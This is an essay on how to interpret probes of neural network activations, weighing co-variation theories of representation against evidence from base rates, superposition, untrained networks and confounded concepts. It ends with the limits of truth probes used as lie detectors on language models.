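Suppose a probe for horses has a true-positive rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A researcher tests it on 10,000 photographs, half of which show a horse. The probe flags 4,750 of the 5,000 horse photographs and 250 of the others. So 95 per cent of the photographs it flags show a horse.

Now suppose that only 1 per cent of the 10,000 photographs show a horse. The probe flags 95 of the 100 horse photographs and 495 of the other 9,900. A horse is present in only 95 of the 590 flagged photographs, or about 16 per cent. In general,

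P(horse, if flagged) = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The network, the direction and the threshold are the same in both cases, and only the mix of photographs has changed.

The state is a reliable indicator of horses if "reliable" means that it responds correctly to horses and to their absence, since it does so 95 per cent of the time for both. But in the second case it isn't reliable if the word means that a horse is likely to be present when the state occurs. Kim's condition, as he states it, doesn't require a choice between these senses, because if the state never occurs without a horse, a horse is present every time it occurs, however rare horses are. Once we allow exceptions, a state can be reliable in one sense and not the other, so anyone who wants to relax the condition has to choose between them.

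Dretske's theory requires the probability of a horse given the signal to be 1. If we lowered that to 0.95, the state would carry the information that a horse is present when the photographs come from the first set, but not when they come from the second. To meet the lower requirement in the second set, the probe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, with the same true-positive rate.

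It would be odd for a network to stop representing horses just because people started sending it fewer pictures of them. This is a reason to define reliability by the true-positive and true-negative rates instead. But then we have to accept that a state could be a reliable indicator of horses even though about five out of six of its occurrences happen without one. Kim's frog example suggests that what a state is about can depend on the environment, but one of the environments in that example contained a different kind of animal, whereas here only the frequency of the animals differs.

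The researcher could also raise the threshold. Perhaps a higher one would lower the false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent and the true-positive rate to 60 per cent. About 92 per cent of the flagged photographs would then show a horse even when horses are rare, but 40 per cent of the horse photographs would go unflagged. Kim's horse state either occurs or doesn't, whereas an activation extends along a direction to some degree, so the researcher has to decide how far it must extend before the state counts as occurring. A higher threshold brings the state closer to occurring "only when" a horse is present, but further from occurring "when" one is.

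### Why a flexible probe gives weaker evidence

A probe can also be nonlinear, such as a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries and combinations of numbers that a single weighted sum can't capture. A probe like this will often be more accurate, but its success is weaker evidence about the network it is attached to.

Linear probes measure how conveniently a layer arranges information, as well as whether the information is there. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion next to the computer file that stores it, printed as a page of code. The file contains at least as much information about the lion as the picture does, but a person in danger from the lion could use only the picture. In a network, each layer computes its activation from the one before, so no layer can contain more information about whether there is a lion than the pixels do. This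 follows from the data processing inequality, by which, if Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then Z has no more information about X than Y has. Yet in ResNet-50, linear probes do much better on later layers.

A sufficiently flexible probe would remove this difference. An image classifier can recognise lions from pixels, so an equally powerful probe could too. Its success on an early layer might show only that the layer still contained the information and that the probe had learned to recognise lions.

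In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a successful probe multiplied the odds of representation by nine. If flexible probes succeed on 99 per cent of layers that represent a concept and 90 per cent of layers that don't (these numbers are also invented), success multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

Kim's condition requires a type of state that occurs if and only if a horse is present, but it doesn't limit what can count as a type of state. If any collection of activations could count, we could take all the activations that horse photographs produce and call that collection the horse state. Even the pixels would then contain a state that co-varies with horses. So an account like Kim's seems to need some limit on what counts as a state, such as requiring a linear boundary.

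This limit matches how a neural network computes. Each layer computes f(Wh + b), so each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the numbers in h, just as a linear probe does. If a linear probe can pick out horses, a neuron in the next layer could in principle pick them out in one step. Garg and colleagues quote an influential argument of this kind from Elhage and colleagues. The probe's success doesn't show that any neuron actually picks out horses.

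Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information about a concept the activations contain. This is right if the aim is to measure information, but the lion example shows that the amount of information alone doesn't distinguish one layer from another very well. Voita and Titov proposed a compromise that measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A short description of the probe and a few corrections are enough if the concept is easy to read off, but the description will be long if the probe has to do most of the computation, even when its final accuracy is high.

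Keeping probes simple helps, but a linear probe can still succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network's training. Researchers check for this by training probes on random labels or on untrained networks.

### Why a linear probe can fail when the information is there

The OthelloGPT result shows how a linear probe can fail to find information that a layer contains. Suppose that a layer has one direction for whose piece is on a square, with the value +1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent, and another direction for whose turn it is, with the value +1 for black and −1 for white. Together these values determine the colour of the piece, which is black when they are equal and white when they differ.

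No linear probe can get all four cases right from these two values. The two black cases average out to (0, 0), and so do the two white ones. A linear probe's score for the average of two cases is the average of its scores for those cases. If both black cases scored above zero and both white cases below, the score at (0, 0) would have to be both above and below zero. A non-linear probe could succeed by multiplying the two values, and earlier researchers had recovered the colours with one. But if the layer works this way, the multiplication happens in the probe. The layer makes it directly available whose piece it is, but the colour still has to be worked out from the information the layer contains.

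Other concepts may have a shape that doesn't suit a linear probe. Lee and colleagues collect examples such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral, and a network that encodes a word's position in a sequence in onion-like layers. If the seven days were equally spaced around a perfect circle, a linear regression predicting the day's number, from 1 to 7, would reach an R² of only about 0.66, because day 7 is next to day 1. But a linear probe could still pick out any single day, since a straight line can separate one point on a circle from the rest. Whether the probe fails depends partly on how the researcher turns the concept into labels.

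A linear probe can also fail when a network encodes every concept along its own direction. This can happen because of superposition, in which a layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so a probe for one concept picks up a little of the others. Garg and colleagues write the probe's output for concept i as a sum over all the concepts:

output for i = sum over j of z_j × (b_i · a_j)

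Here z_j is how strongly concept j applies to the input, a_j is the vector that the network adds for it, and b_i is the probe's direction. The term for j = i is what the researcher wants to measure, and the other terms are interference. For example, a horse might add 1 to the output of a horse probe, while a saddle, a fence and a rider's hat each add 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe works well for most photographs. But in a photograph of a saddle and a rider's hat on a fence, the interference adds up to 0.6, so the probe would wrongly predict a horse.

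Interference matters more when many concepts apply at once. With k concepts, each can contribute at most about ε/k if the total error is to stay below ε. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so 1/√d must be smaller than ε/k, and d must therefore be larger than k²/ε². Doubling the number of concepts that apply at once would require about four times as many neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions does much better than this. For non-linear methods, the number of neurons needed grows only in proportion to k, because these methods can look for the smallest set of concepts that explains the whole activation. For the photograph above, such a method could find that the saddle, the fence and the hat explain the whole activation without a horse.

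In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare linear and non-linear recovery for a layer that encodes a million concepts, of which 100 apply at a time. Recovering them would take about 920 neurons with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model's layer has 4,096 neurons, enough for the non-linear method but far too few for the linear one. These figures are rough because the theorems leave out constant factors. They also concern recovering all million concepts from every possible combination, and a network might still keep the directions for a few common concepts almost free of interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) accordingly draws the distinction separately for each concept, based on whether a linear decoder can recover it with an R² close to 1.

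Superposition can also hide a probe's failure. If saddles, fences and riders' hats never appear together without a horse in the researcher's training or test photographs, the probe might score perfectly on the held-out test set and then fail on new photographs that combine them differently. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that linear probes are prone to this failure.

For these reasons, *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it a misuse of probing to conclude from a low score that a network doesn't encode a concept. With enough data and a well-fitted probe, a low score supports the narrower conclusion that no weighted sum of that layer's numbers picks out the concept on those inputs. This means no single neuron in the next layer could pick it out in the simple way a linear probe does.

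## Can a probe succeed on a network that was never trained?

Linear probes often do well on the activations of untrained networks, sometimes as well as on those of trained ones. An untrained network's weights are random numbers that no photograph has influenced, so it would be surprising if the network already represented horses, or where people are standing in a picture. These results are a hard case for the view that co-variation is enough for representation, because an untrained network's activations can co-vary with a concept even though the network has learned nothing.

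### How many labels a probe can fit by chance

A linear probe can fit coin-toss labels on thousands of inputs if the activations contain enough numbers, and a simple count shows why. For an activation of d numbers, the probe has d weights and one constant, so a researcher can adjust d + 1 numbers. If she wants it to give the score s₁ to the first input, s₂ to the second and so on, each input adds one equation:

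w · hᵢ + b = sᵢ

With d + 1 inputs, there are as many equations as unknowns, so the equations have a solution for any choice of scores, provided the activations are in general position (in a plane, this means that no three of them lie on one line). Therefore, however the inputs are labelled, some probe gives exactly +1 on every "yes" and −1 on every "no". If an activation has 768 numbers, a common size, a probe can fit any labelling of 769 inputs.

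With more than d + 1 inputs, a linear probe can't fit every labelling. The Othello example had four points in a plane, where d + 1 = 3. A probe can fit 14 of the 16 labellings of those points, and the colour of the piece is one of the two it can't fit. In general, the proportion of labellings of N inputs that a probe can fit equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For d = 768, this is over 99.9 per cent with 1,400 inputs, exactly half with 1,538 and less than one in 20,000 with 1,700.

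A probe's perfect score on its training inputs means very little unless there are well over twice as many inputs as numbers in the activation. Researchers therefore rely on its score on new inputs.

### Random labels for words

Suppose a probe has to predict a word's part of speech from the word's activation. Even if the test sentences are new, most of their words also occur in the training sentences, so the probe could do well by identifying each word and giving the usual part of speech it has memorised for that word.

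Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising words. They took the 45 part-of-speech labels of a standard collection of English text and gave each word in the vocabulary one of them at random. "Run" might get the label for adverbs, and it would keep that label in every sentence, whether it was a noun or a verb there. They call this a control task. The labels follow no rule, so a probe has to learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is then

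selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the real labels right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. A probe that can learn an arbitrary label for most of the vocabulary might owe much of its accuracy on the real labels to memorization.

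Hewitt and Liang also tested a partly untrained network, which used ELMo's trained vectors for individual words but combined them with random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on this network and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more. It was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising words in the untrained network. Accuracy alone may therefore understate what the second layer had learned about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also mention an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman, in which probes did almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, but clearly worse when both were given fewer training examples.

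Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same method to part-of-speech labels. But selectivity is hard to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a lookup table with no learned weights solves a control task as well as any method can. The table returns the label a word had in the training text, or the most common label if the word is new. They doubt that such an easy and unnatural task is a good comparison for a real one.

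Accuracy on the random labels also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's results, it rose from 65.2 per cent on ELMo's second layer to 75.7 per cent on the untrained network. In both cases, selectivity reflects how easily the activations identify words as well as how much the probe can memorise.

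The control task also raises a problem for co-variation theories. Suppose "run", "blue" and "Tuesday" are among the words that happen to get label 12. If a probe can tell fairly reliably which words have that label, ELMo's activations co-vary with it. But Hewitt and Liang made up the labels after ELMo was trained, and it would be very odd to say that ELMo had represented label 12 all along. A defender could say that ELMo represents the individual words and that the probe supplies the list of which ones have label 12. This seems right, but it relies on a distinction between what the network represents and what merely follows from it, and activations can co-vary with both.

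### Why random weights can be enough

Memorising words can't explain why a probe succeeds on pictures, because every test picture is new. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a different explanation, based on a 2007 result about random features.

In the Othello example, no linear probe could detect whether two values, x and y, were equal when each was +1 or −1. But if a layer contains two neurons, one computing max(0, x + y) and the other max(0, −x − y), their outputs add up to 2 when x and y are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer succeeds. An untrained layer can work almost as well. If it has a dozen neurons with random weights, each responds to an arbitrary combination of x and y, and a weighted sum of their responses will almost certainly separate the equal cases from the unequal ones.

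The same thing happens on a larger scale. Each neuron in a random layer computes some curved function of the input, and the probe adds these functions together with weights of its own choosing. With enough different curves to add, it can come close to almost any smooth function. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a good linear probe for k concepts exists, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of random features d satisfies

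d ≥ k K² R² ÷ (ε δ).

Here ε is the average squared error we are willing to accept, K is the largest value a feature can take, and R measures how complicated the concepts are as functions of the input. The proof starts by writing each concept as a weighted average over all possible random features. A layer with d neurons is a random sample of d of those features, and the squared error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For one concept with K = 1, R = 2 and ε = 0.05, 800 neurons are enough, with a 10 per cent risk of failure.

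The result shows that good weights for the probe exist, but a researcher with few labelled examples may not find them. It also applies only to concepts that are smooth enough functions of the input. The height of a ball in a plain picture changes gradually as the pixels change, but whether a photograph shows a horse depends on the pixels in a very complicated way. For a concept like that, R might be enormous, and the result could then require far more neurons than any real network has.

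### Two ways for a probe to succeed

A linear probe could therefore succeed on two very different kinds of network. If two numbers, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position, determine each picture, the activation moves over a surface as they vary. That surface could be a flat sheet with the two positions as its length and width, or a sheet that bends through hundreds of other dimensions but still has two directions that give the positions. The probe works equally well on both because its output depends only on the directions it reads.

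Kutluozen and colleagues call the flat case a linear world model. A network has one if its activation for an input x is

h(x) = W z(x) + μ + r(x),

where z(x) lists the factors that generated the picture, rescaled to be uncorrelated and to have a variance of 1. W is a table of weights, μ is a constant list and r(x) is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors. The remainder has to be small: its average squared length may be at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute. If σ² is 0.1, for example, the factors account for at least ten elevenths of everything that varies in the activation. A successful probe requires much less, because the factors could account for one per cent of the variation and still be perfectly decodable.

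They propose three tests for distinguishing the cases. One is reverse predictivity, which uses a linear regression to predict the whole activation from the factors. Its score is an R², the share of the activation's variance that the factors explain. Suppose 12 of the 768 numbers in an activation are the 12 factors, and the other 756 vary just as much but are uncorrelated with the factors. A probe that predicts the factors from the activation then has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 12 ÷ 768, or about 0.016.

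The reverse R² has a ceiling because 12 factors can explain variation along at most 12 directions. It can't exceed the share of variance in the 12 directions along which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report what fraction of the ceiling a network reaches. Their test of spectral concentration measures how well the factors predict the activation's position along each of these same directions, weighting all the directions equally.

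The transfer test involves training a probe on pictures in one visual style and applying it to pictures in another. If the network encodes position the same way regardless of style, the probe should still work.

In a simulation with two known factors, random networks behaved as the theory predicts. Their forward R² was close to 1 once they were about 100 neurons wide, while their reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues then trained networks to report the two factors. With 1,024 neurons, these also had a forward R² of 1.000, but their reverse R² was 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without one. The penalty probably matters because reading a factor off a direction with little variation takes large weights, so penalizing them favours directions that vary more. So even training a network on exactly these factors doesn't guarantee a linear world model.

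### A trained and an untrained image model

The main experiment used DINOv3-B/16, a vision model that learned from images without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and drew every scene in two styles, underwater and western. The probes had to recover 12 numbers, the horizontal position and depth of each figure. For comparison, the researchers also probed the same architecture with random weights.

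| Measurement | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within one style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The last two rows give the correlation between predicted and true positions, using activations averaged over the parts of the picture. The other rows use a single summary activation for the whole picture.

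Researchers usually apply the penalty in the first two rows to discourage large probe weights, which reduces overfitting. Activations in the untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance than in the trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read anything from them. A fixed penalty therefore puts the untrained network at a disadvantage, and tuning the penalty doubled that network's score. Anyone who compares trained and untrained networks with a fixed penalty may be measuring this difference in scale as much as anything training added.

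Training still made a large difference, especially for small objects. With the fixed penalty, the untrained network's forward R² was 0.41 for the people but 0.17 for the animals, which take up fewer pixels. For the turtle's horizontal position, training raised it from 0.03 to 0.76. This is roughly what one would expect if random features only capture things that change a large part of the picture.

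The reverse R² differs more between the networks, by a factor of about ten, but the trained network's score of 0.18 is still far below 1. In the underwater style, the trained network reached 35 per cent of its ceiling and the untrained one 5 per cent. Kutluozen and colleagues place DINOv3 between a random network and a linear world model.

The trained network also showed only partial transfer between styles. The correlation of 0.65 ignores errors of scale, and without a correction for scale the predictions were useless. With a correction fitted to half of the pictures in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. A state that indicates position very reliably in one style does so much less reliably in the other, so whether it meets a condition like Kim's depends on whether a change of style counts as a departure from normal conditions.

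### When training makes little difference

Other comparisons were less favourable to trained networks. On the same scenes, an untrained ResNet-50 reached a forward R² of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the trained version, and also transferred better between styles. Kutluozen and colleagues leave this network out of their totals because some of its settings normally come from training data. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of a single object against a plain background, trained and untrained DINOv3 both reached a forward R² of 0.96, but the untrained network had a reverse R² of 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the trained one.

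The likely reason is that these pictures contain little apart from the factors. A linear regression from the factors explained 84 per cent of the variance in the raw pixels of 3D Shapes, so a random network that stays close to its input will also get a high score. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Some results also depended on how the researchers coded the factors as numbers, for instance whether they treated a hue as an angle or as a position in a list. For two of the six combinations of model and dataset, this choice determined whether the trained or the untrained network had the higher reverse R².

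The result was clearer on real photographs. On pictures of celebrities' faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, trained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceiling, while untrained ones reached 7 to 11 per cent.

A low score doesn't show that a network fails to represent a concept, either. The reverse R² and spectral concentration measure how much of an activation's variance a set of factors accounts for linearly. A direction for horses might be perfectly reliable yet contribute very little variance, because few photographs show horses and the network also has to encode everything else. Arranging the days of the week in a circle would also lower a model's score. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model decoded positions better than the smallest (a forward R² of 0.914 against 0.855), yet its reverse R² was lower (0.169 against 0.257). The lower reverse R² more likely reflects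 the many other things the larger model encodes than a worse representation of positions.

The most striking near-tie between trained and untrained networks comes from chemistry. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that designs molecules by choosing one chemical reaction after another. Training rewarded it for molecules with high drug-likeness scores. Linear probes on its activations for 32,054 molecules predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for an untrained copy of the architecture. Across the eleven properties they tested, the probe scores for the two networks differed by at most 0.036. They tried only one set of random weights, but another would be unlikely to change the results much.

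Training had clearly changed the network, since the trained version could produce high-scoring molecules that chemists could make and the untrained one could not. The probes didn't detect this change. Every property they tested follows from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this comparison routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" in its brain because they had not corrected for the number of places they looked. The proposal is to train the same probe on, say, 100 random versions of a network and calculate

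p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) ÷ 101.

If no random version does as well as the trained network, p is about 0.01. When the paper applied this test to BERT, a language model, probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

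Such a test shows different things depending on which weights are random. In an experiment on the latitude and longitude of places, the paper kept a language model's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. A probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the word vectors alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. Most of what a probe could read from the random layers therefore came from the training of the word vectors. Randomising every weight would have shown what training contributed as a whole.

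Probes on untrained networks don't always come close to matching probes on trained ones. In nuclear physics, *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) reports that probes on untrained networks sorted events in a particle detector much better than a naive classifier did, and that training improved the results further. How well a probe does on an untrained network depends on the concept, the architecture and the inputs.

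### If co-variation were enough

Some untrained networks come about as close to meeting Kim's condition as trained ones. In the simulation, the random networks' states tracked both factors almost perfectly, and the remaining error would shrink with more neurons. Requiring a linear boundary doesn't exclude these states, because a linear probe finds them.

If co-variation is enough for representation, the untrained network represents the positions of the objects. A defender of the co-variation view might reply that conditions inside this network aren't normal, since Kim's normal conditions include working eyes and the network doesn't work yet. But the network computes exactly what its weights specify, so it isn't broken in the way a damaged eye is. It fails only at the task people intend it for, and appealing to that task adds a requirement beyond co-variation.

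One response is to accept that a random network can represent position. Someone who already thinks tree rings represent a tree's age has no special reason to deny it. But representation then becomes very common. On the scenes with people and animals, a linear probe on the raw pixels reached a forward R² of 0.995, better than on any of the networks. By this standard, the pixels represent where the turtle is, and do so more reliably than DINOv3. It would then be true that the network represents position, but we could infer nothing from this about what the network had learned. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare how well, and over what range of pictures, position can be read from the network before and after training.

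Someone who finds this too generous can say that untrained networks don't represent these things. Each success on an untrained network is then a case where the probe succeeds without representation, which also affects how much a probe's success counts as evidence. For drug-likeness, the probe did about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, so its success hardly changes the odds that the trained network represents drug-likeness. For the turtle's position, the probe almost completely failed on the untrained network, so the result on the trained one is much stronger evidence. Similar success on both networks doesn't show that the trained network lacks a representation, though, because the architecture may supply the information without training, and the trained network may depend on it heavily.

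A defender of this second response must also explain what the untrained network lacks. The geometry of a linear world model does not work as the criterion, because it would rank the untrained network above the trained one on 3D Shapes and the smallest model highest in the DINOv3 family. The defender could instead require that the co-variation result from learning, or that the network use the state in its later computation.

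## If two concepts go together, which one does the state represent?

Suppose a state in a trained network occurs exactly when a photograph shows a horse, and in this collection the photographs with horses are also the ones with grass. The state then co-varies with grass just as well as with horses, so we can't tell which of the two it represents from the correlation or from the fact that the network has learned something. Kim raises a more general version of this problem against the indicator account.

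### Horses, horse genes and parts of horses

Whenever a horse is nearby in good light, so are horse genes, light reflected from the horse, and the horse's attached parts. A state that co-varies with one of these under good viewing conditions co-varies with all of them. Yet someone can believe that there is a horse in the field without believing anything about genes, as people did long before anyone had heard of genes.

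The problem follows from the form of condition (C), on which a state M has the content p if, under optimal conditions, M occurs if and only if p obtains. Suppose that p and q are coextensive under those conditions, meaning that one obtains exactly when the other does. Then:

Suppose an internal state M occurs if and only if p holds, and p holds if and only if q holds. Then M occurs if and only if q holds.

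The same argument works with p and q swapped, so (C) gives M both contents or neither. If a defender of (C) accepts that M has both, then, because (C) is a condition on belief, anyone who believed that a horse was near would also believe that horse genes were near.

When a horse in a field causes M, light first travels from the horse to the eye and forms an image on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that requiring normal conditions does not rule out these intermediate causes as what M represents. Good light is one of the normal conditions, and in good light a retinal image accompanies every horse the perceiver sees. Hearing has the same problem, since a barking dog also makes the eardrum vibrate.

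Requiring M's content to be a cause of M doesn't settle what M represents, because every link in the chain from horse to M is a cause of M. Choosing whatever co-varies most closely with M makes things worse. When a bush at dusk causes M, there is no horse, but there is a horse-like image on the retina, so the image predicts M better than horses do. In an image classifier, the activations depend only on the pixels, so the state occurs if and only if the input belongs to a certain set of pixel patterns. Membership in that set therefore co-varies perfectly with the state, which the presence of a horse is unlikely to do.

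One reply is to look for states that several different causal chains can produce. An animal might have a state that occurs when it sees, hears or smells a horse. This state doesn't co-vary with a retinal image of a horse, since there is no such image when the animal only hears the horse, and the horse is the obvious thing that the three cases share. The same might be true of a direction in a model that takes both pictures and text, if photographs of horses and the word "horse" both activate it. This narrows the choice, but the state still co-varies with the presence of a horse-like image, sound or smell, so the reply also needs a reason to exclude contents made up of alternatives.

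### What more data can separate

Horses and grass appear together in a collection of photographs because of where people happen to take pictures. Photographs of horses on a beach would break this correlation. More photographs from the same source might not, since a million pictures of horses on grass separate the two concepts no better than a thousand.

The correlation between horses and horse genes is lawful, because every horse has them, but it can still fail, since a test tube of horse blood contains the genes without the horse. If looking at test tubes is part of the optimal conditions, then M doesn't co-vary with horse genes, because M doesn't occur when the subject looks at the tube. Similarly, a good enough hologram would produce the light a horse reflects without a horse being there. A researcher can easily create such cases for a network, since she can give it any pixels. But these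 cases only count for (C) if they belong to the optimal conditions, and a hologram of a horse is not a normal thing to see.

No example can separate horses from attached horse parts, because neither can exist without the other. (The philosopher W. V. Quine made this point famous with rabbits.) Similarly, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. If a network learned to detect such triangles perfectly, we couldn't tell from its responses to any drawings whether its state represented the sides or the angles. We would need evidence other than co-variation with the input, such as whether the earlier layers compare lengths or angles.

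### How a probe can score 95 per cent on the wrong concept

Most concepts that go together in a test set do so imperfectly. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 test photographs, and a state in the network tracks grass without error.

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 475 | 25 |
| No horse | 25 | 475 |

A probe for horses that picks out this state predicts a horse in all 500 photographs with grass. It is right about the 475 photographs of horses on grass and the 475 with neither, so its accuracy, true-positive rate and true-negative rate are all 95 per cent. It is wrong about all 50 photographs that contain a horse or grass but not both.

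A different state might track horses but err at random on one photograph in twenty. A probe that picks out this state would also score about 95 per cent overall, but it would score about 95 per cent on those 50 photographs too. Five of those photographs are enough to distinguish the two states, even though the overall score can't, because a probe with random errors would get all five wrong with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

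Many real probes probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a layer has one direction for horses and another for grass, and the two always appear together in the training photographs. The labels fit both directions equally well, so the probe may end up with a direction about halfway between them, which gives a horse on sand about half the score of a horse on grass. The network has a state that tracks horses, but the probe hasn't isolated it. So when a probe fails on cases that separate two concepts, that is stronger evidence that the direction it found doesn't represent the concept than that nothing else in the layer does.

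### A horse probe that never saw a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do from correlated features. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained a probe on 50 photographs that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then ran it on other photographs without the object until it had wrongly detected the object in 50 of them. They trained a new probe to separate these 50 false alarms from ordinary photographs without the object. The new horse probe was therefore trained without any activations from photographs of horses.

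They tested both probes on 100 photographs with the object and 100 without. The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the probes trained on false alarms averaged 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The two directions in each pair were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0. For comparison, probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same kind of room, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

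Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated pictures that activated each probe's direction as strongly as possible. The pictures for the ordinary horse probe included grass or hay as well as horse-like parts. The probe for buildings often relied on an upper corner of the photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

The 74 per cent may overstate the role of the background. A false alarm for horses could easily be a cow, and a probe trained on cows might learn about legs and fur, which have more to do with being a horse than hay does. Each probe also had only 100 training photographs, and all 148 probes fitted theirs perfectly, as expected with so many numbers in each activation. There was also some evidence that the directions captured part of the intended concept. A small step along the dog direction raised the network's score for a dog breed about 70 per cent of the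 time, compared with about half the time for most other classes.

### A concept that the network never met

A test set can also make a concept seem important to a network that never had a chance to learn it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise melanoma and other skin conditions. They then inserted a microscope lens, which was absent from the training images, into some of the test photographs, mostly ones showing melanoma. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe for the lens improved until the lens accounted for 12 per cent of the total probe scores across all 18 concepts tested.

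The classifier's weights stayed the same throughout. The more often a lens accompanied melanoma, the better a state that tracked melanoma could predict the lens. If the correlation had been perfect and these photographs counted as the normal conditions, then under condition (C) the melanoma state would have had the content "there is a microscope lens here". It is hard to believe that editing the test photographs can give a network's state new content.

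The ICON method estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after controlling for the other concepts. The lens explained less than 1 per cent in the last two layers of this classifier. When Rane and colleagues put the lens into the training photographs as well, it explained more of the output the more often it accompanied melanoma, reaching 43 per cent of what the listed concepts explained.

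They also applied the method to a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans. The network was right 60 per cent of the time. Probes gave high scores to sex, drinking and several facts about health, while ICON mainly picked out sex. When the researchers retrained the network on people among whom sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy dropped to 53 per cent, barely above chance. In another network, which predicted people's age from brain scans, employment status had the highest probe score after age. But a separate statistical test found no evidence that the predictions depended on employment once age and several other facts were taken into account.

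This method works when concepts overlap only partly. If two concepts share some of the variance in a layer, no calculation can determine which of them the shared part belongs to. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and assign the shared part to whichever concept contributes more strongly. This rule reduces false alarms, but it is a convention. If two concepts applied to exactly the same examples in the test set, the method would have no data with which to distinguish them.

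### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers who want to know whether a language model is lying often train probes to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30b, using statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. On scientific statements, which they had left out of the training set, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions of these, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised their accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53 and 60 per cent.

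A score below 50 per cent is evidence about what a probe is tracking. Levinstein and Herrmann mention the possibility that a probe tracks "true and contains no negation". Such a probe would call every negated statement false, and would be right about half the time. To do worse, a probe has to get the answer backwards fairly often. This would happen if it tracked whether the main words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not". Belonging together goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

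Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that nearly coincide with truth, such as being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. They compare the problem to a classifier that learns to recognise cows by grass and camels by sand. A photograph of a cow on sand would expose that mistake. A researcher could similarly use popular misconceptions to separate truth from common belief. But to separate truth from what scientists accept, she would need to know which statements scientists are wrong about, and she usually can't.

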